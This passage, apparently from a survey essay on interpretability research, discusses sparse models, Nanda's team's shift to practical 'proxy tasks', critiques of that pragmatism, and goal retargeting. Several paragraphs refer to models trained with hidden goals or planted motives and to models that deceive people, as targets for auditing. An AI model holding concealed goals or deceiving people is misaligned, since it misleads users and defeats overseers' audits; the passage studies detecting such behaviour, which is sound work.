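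Gao cites his team's language models, trained to have very few connections, as evidence of progress. The team explained behaviours about as complex as GPT-2's name-picking with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The GPT-2 circuit had 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, without counting the neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team built new models that were easier to interpret. Gao thinks the technique could be extended to existing ones. Barez and colleagues see such models as a possible middle way, since they pursue complete understanding through practical design changes. Google DeepMind sees no sign that they will become cheap enough for frontier models.

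Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise. A commenter on the post argued that the goal was unattainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if the aim is only to be more confident than before.

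### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Nanda's team pursued complete reverse-engineering until it was disappointed with the results. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, and measured progress mainly by how accurately the features reconstructed the activations. The team later decided that it had learned little from this, and it learned more by testing the features on practical tasks. The features were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, including planning, but simpler probes and steering vectors usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were interested in.

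The team now starts with a goal that would make advanced AI safer and chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team tries to decide within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* similarly argues that people should judge explanations partly by what they make possible.

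The search for goals fits this approach quite well, since one of the team's examples of a good proxy task is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Work on networks like the maze-solving mouse fits less well. The team worries that very small or artificial models have quirks that won't carry over to frontier systems, so it wants such projects to have an especially convincing link to safety.

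One commenter on the post objected that people can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its expected benefits, least of all within ten years. The commenter also thought that much of AI safety research had stopped trying to solve the whole problem. Shah replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that many people expect them to reduce the risk substantially. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should do open-ended science, but thinks that too many already prefer it.

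Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) that the compromise itself is unstable, because research can improve a safety measure without explaining anything, or explain something without improving the measure. If only the measure counts, interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with people who don't. Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, where nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives a milder warning that pragmatism without discipline can mean succeeding at easy tasks while avoiding harder questions about whether the results generalise.

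The danger is real, but it depends on which tasks researchers choose. Google DeepMind also counts making a surprising prediction as a proxy task, such as predicting that one small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. Predictions like this test understanding as well as usefulness. Natural language autoencoders helped auditors find a planted motive, but they did badly at predicting what a model would have done in a different situation. A team that tested only whether they helped auditors would have been too optimistic about them.

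The pragmatic view is hardest to reconcile with retargeting. As Shah pointed out in 2022, tools that only partly work can still improve other safety methods, but they don't let anyone replace a goal. So anyone who judges research by its results over the next few years has little reason to work on retargeting. Gao warns that many practical methods will eventually stop working, which is a reason for some people to work on retargeting anyway.
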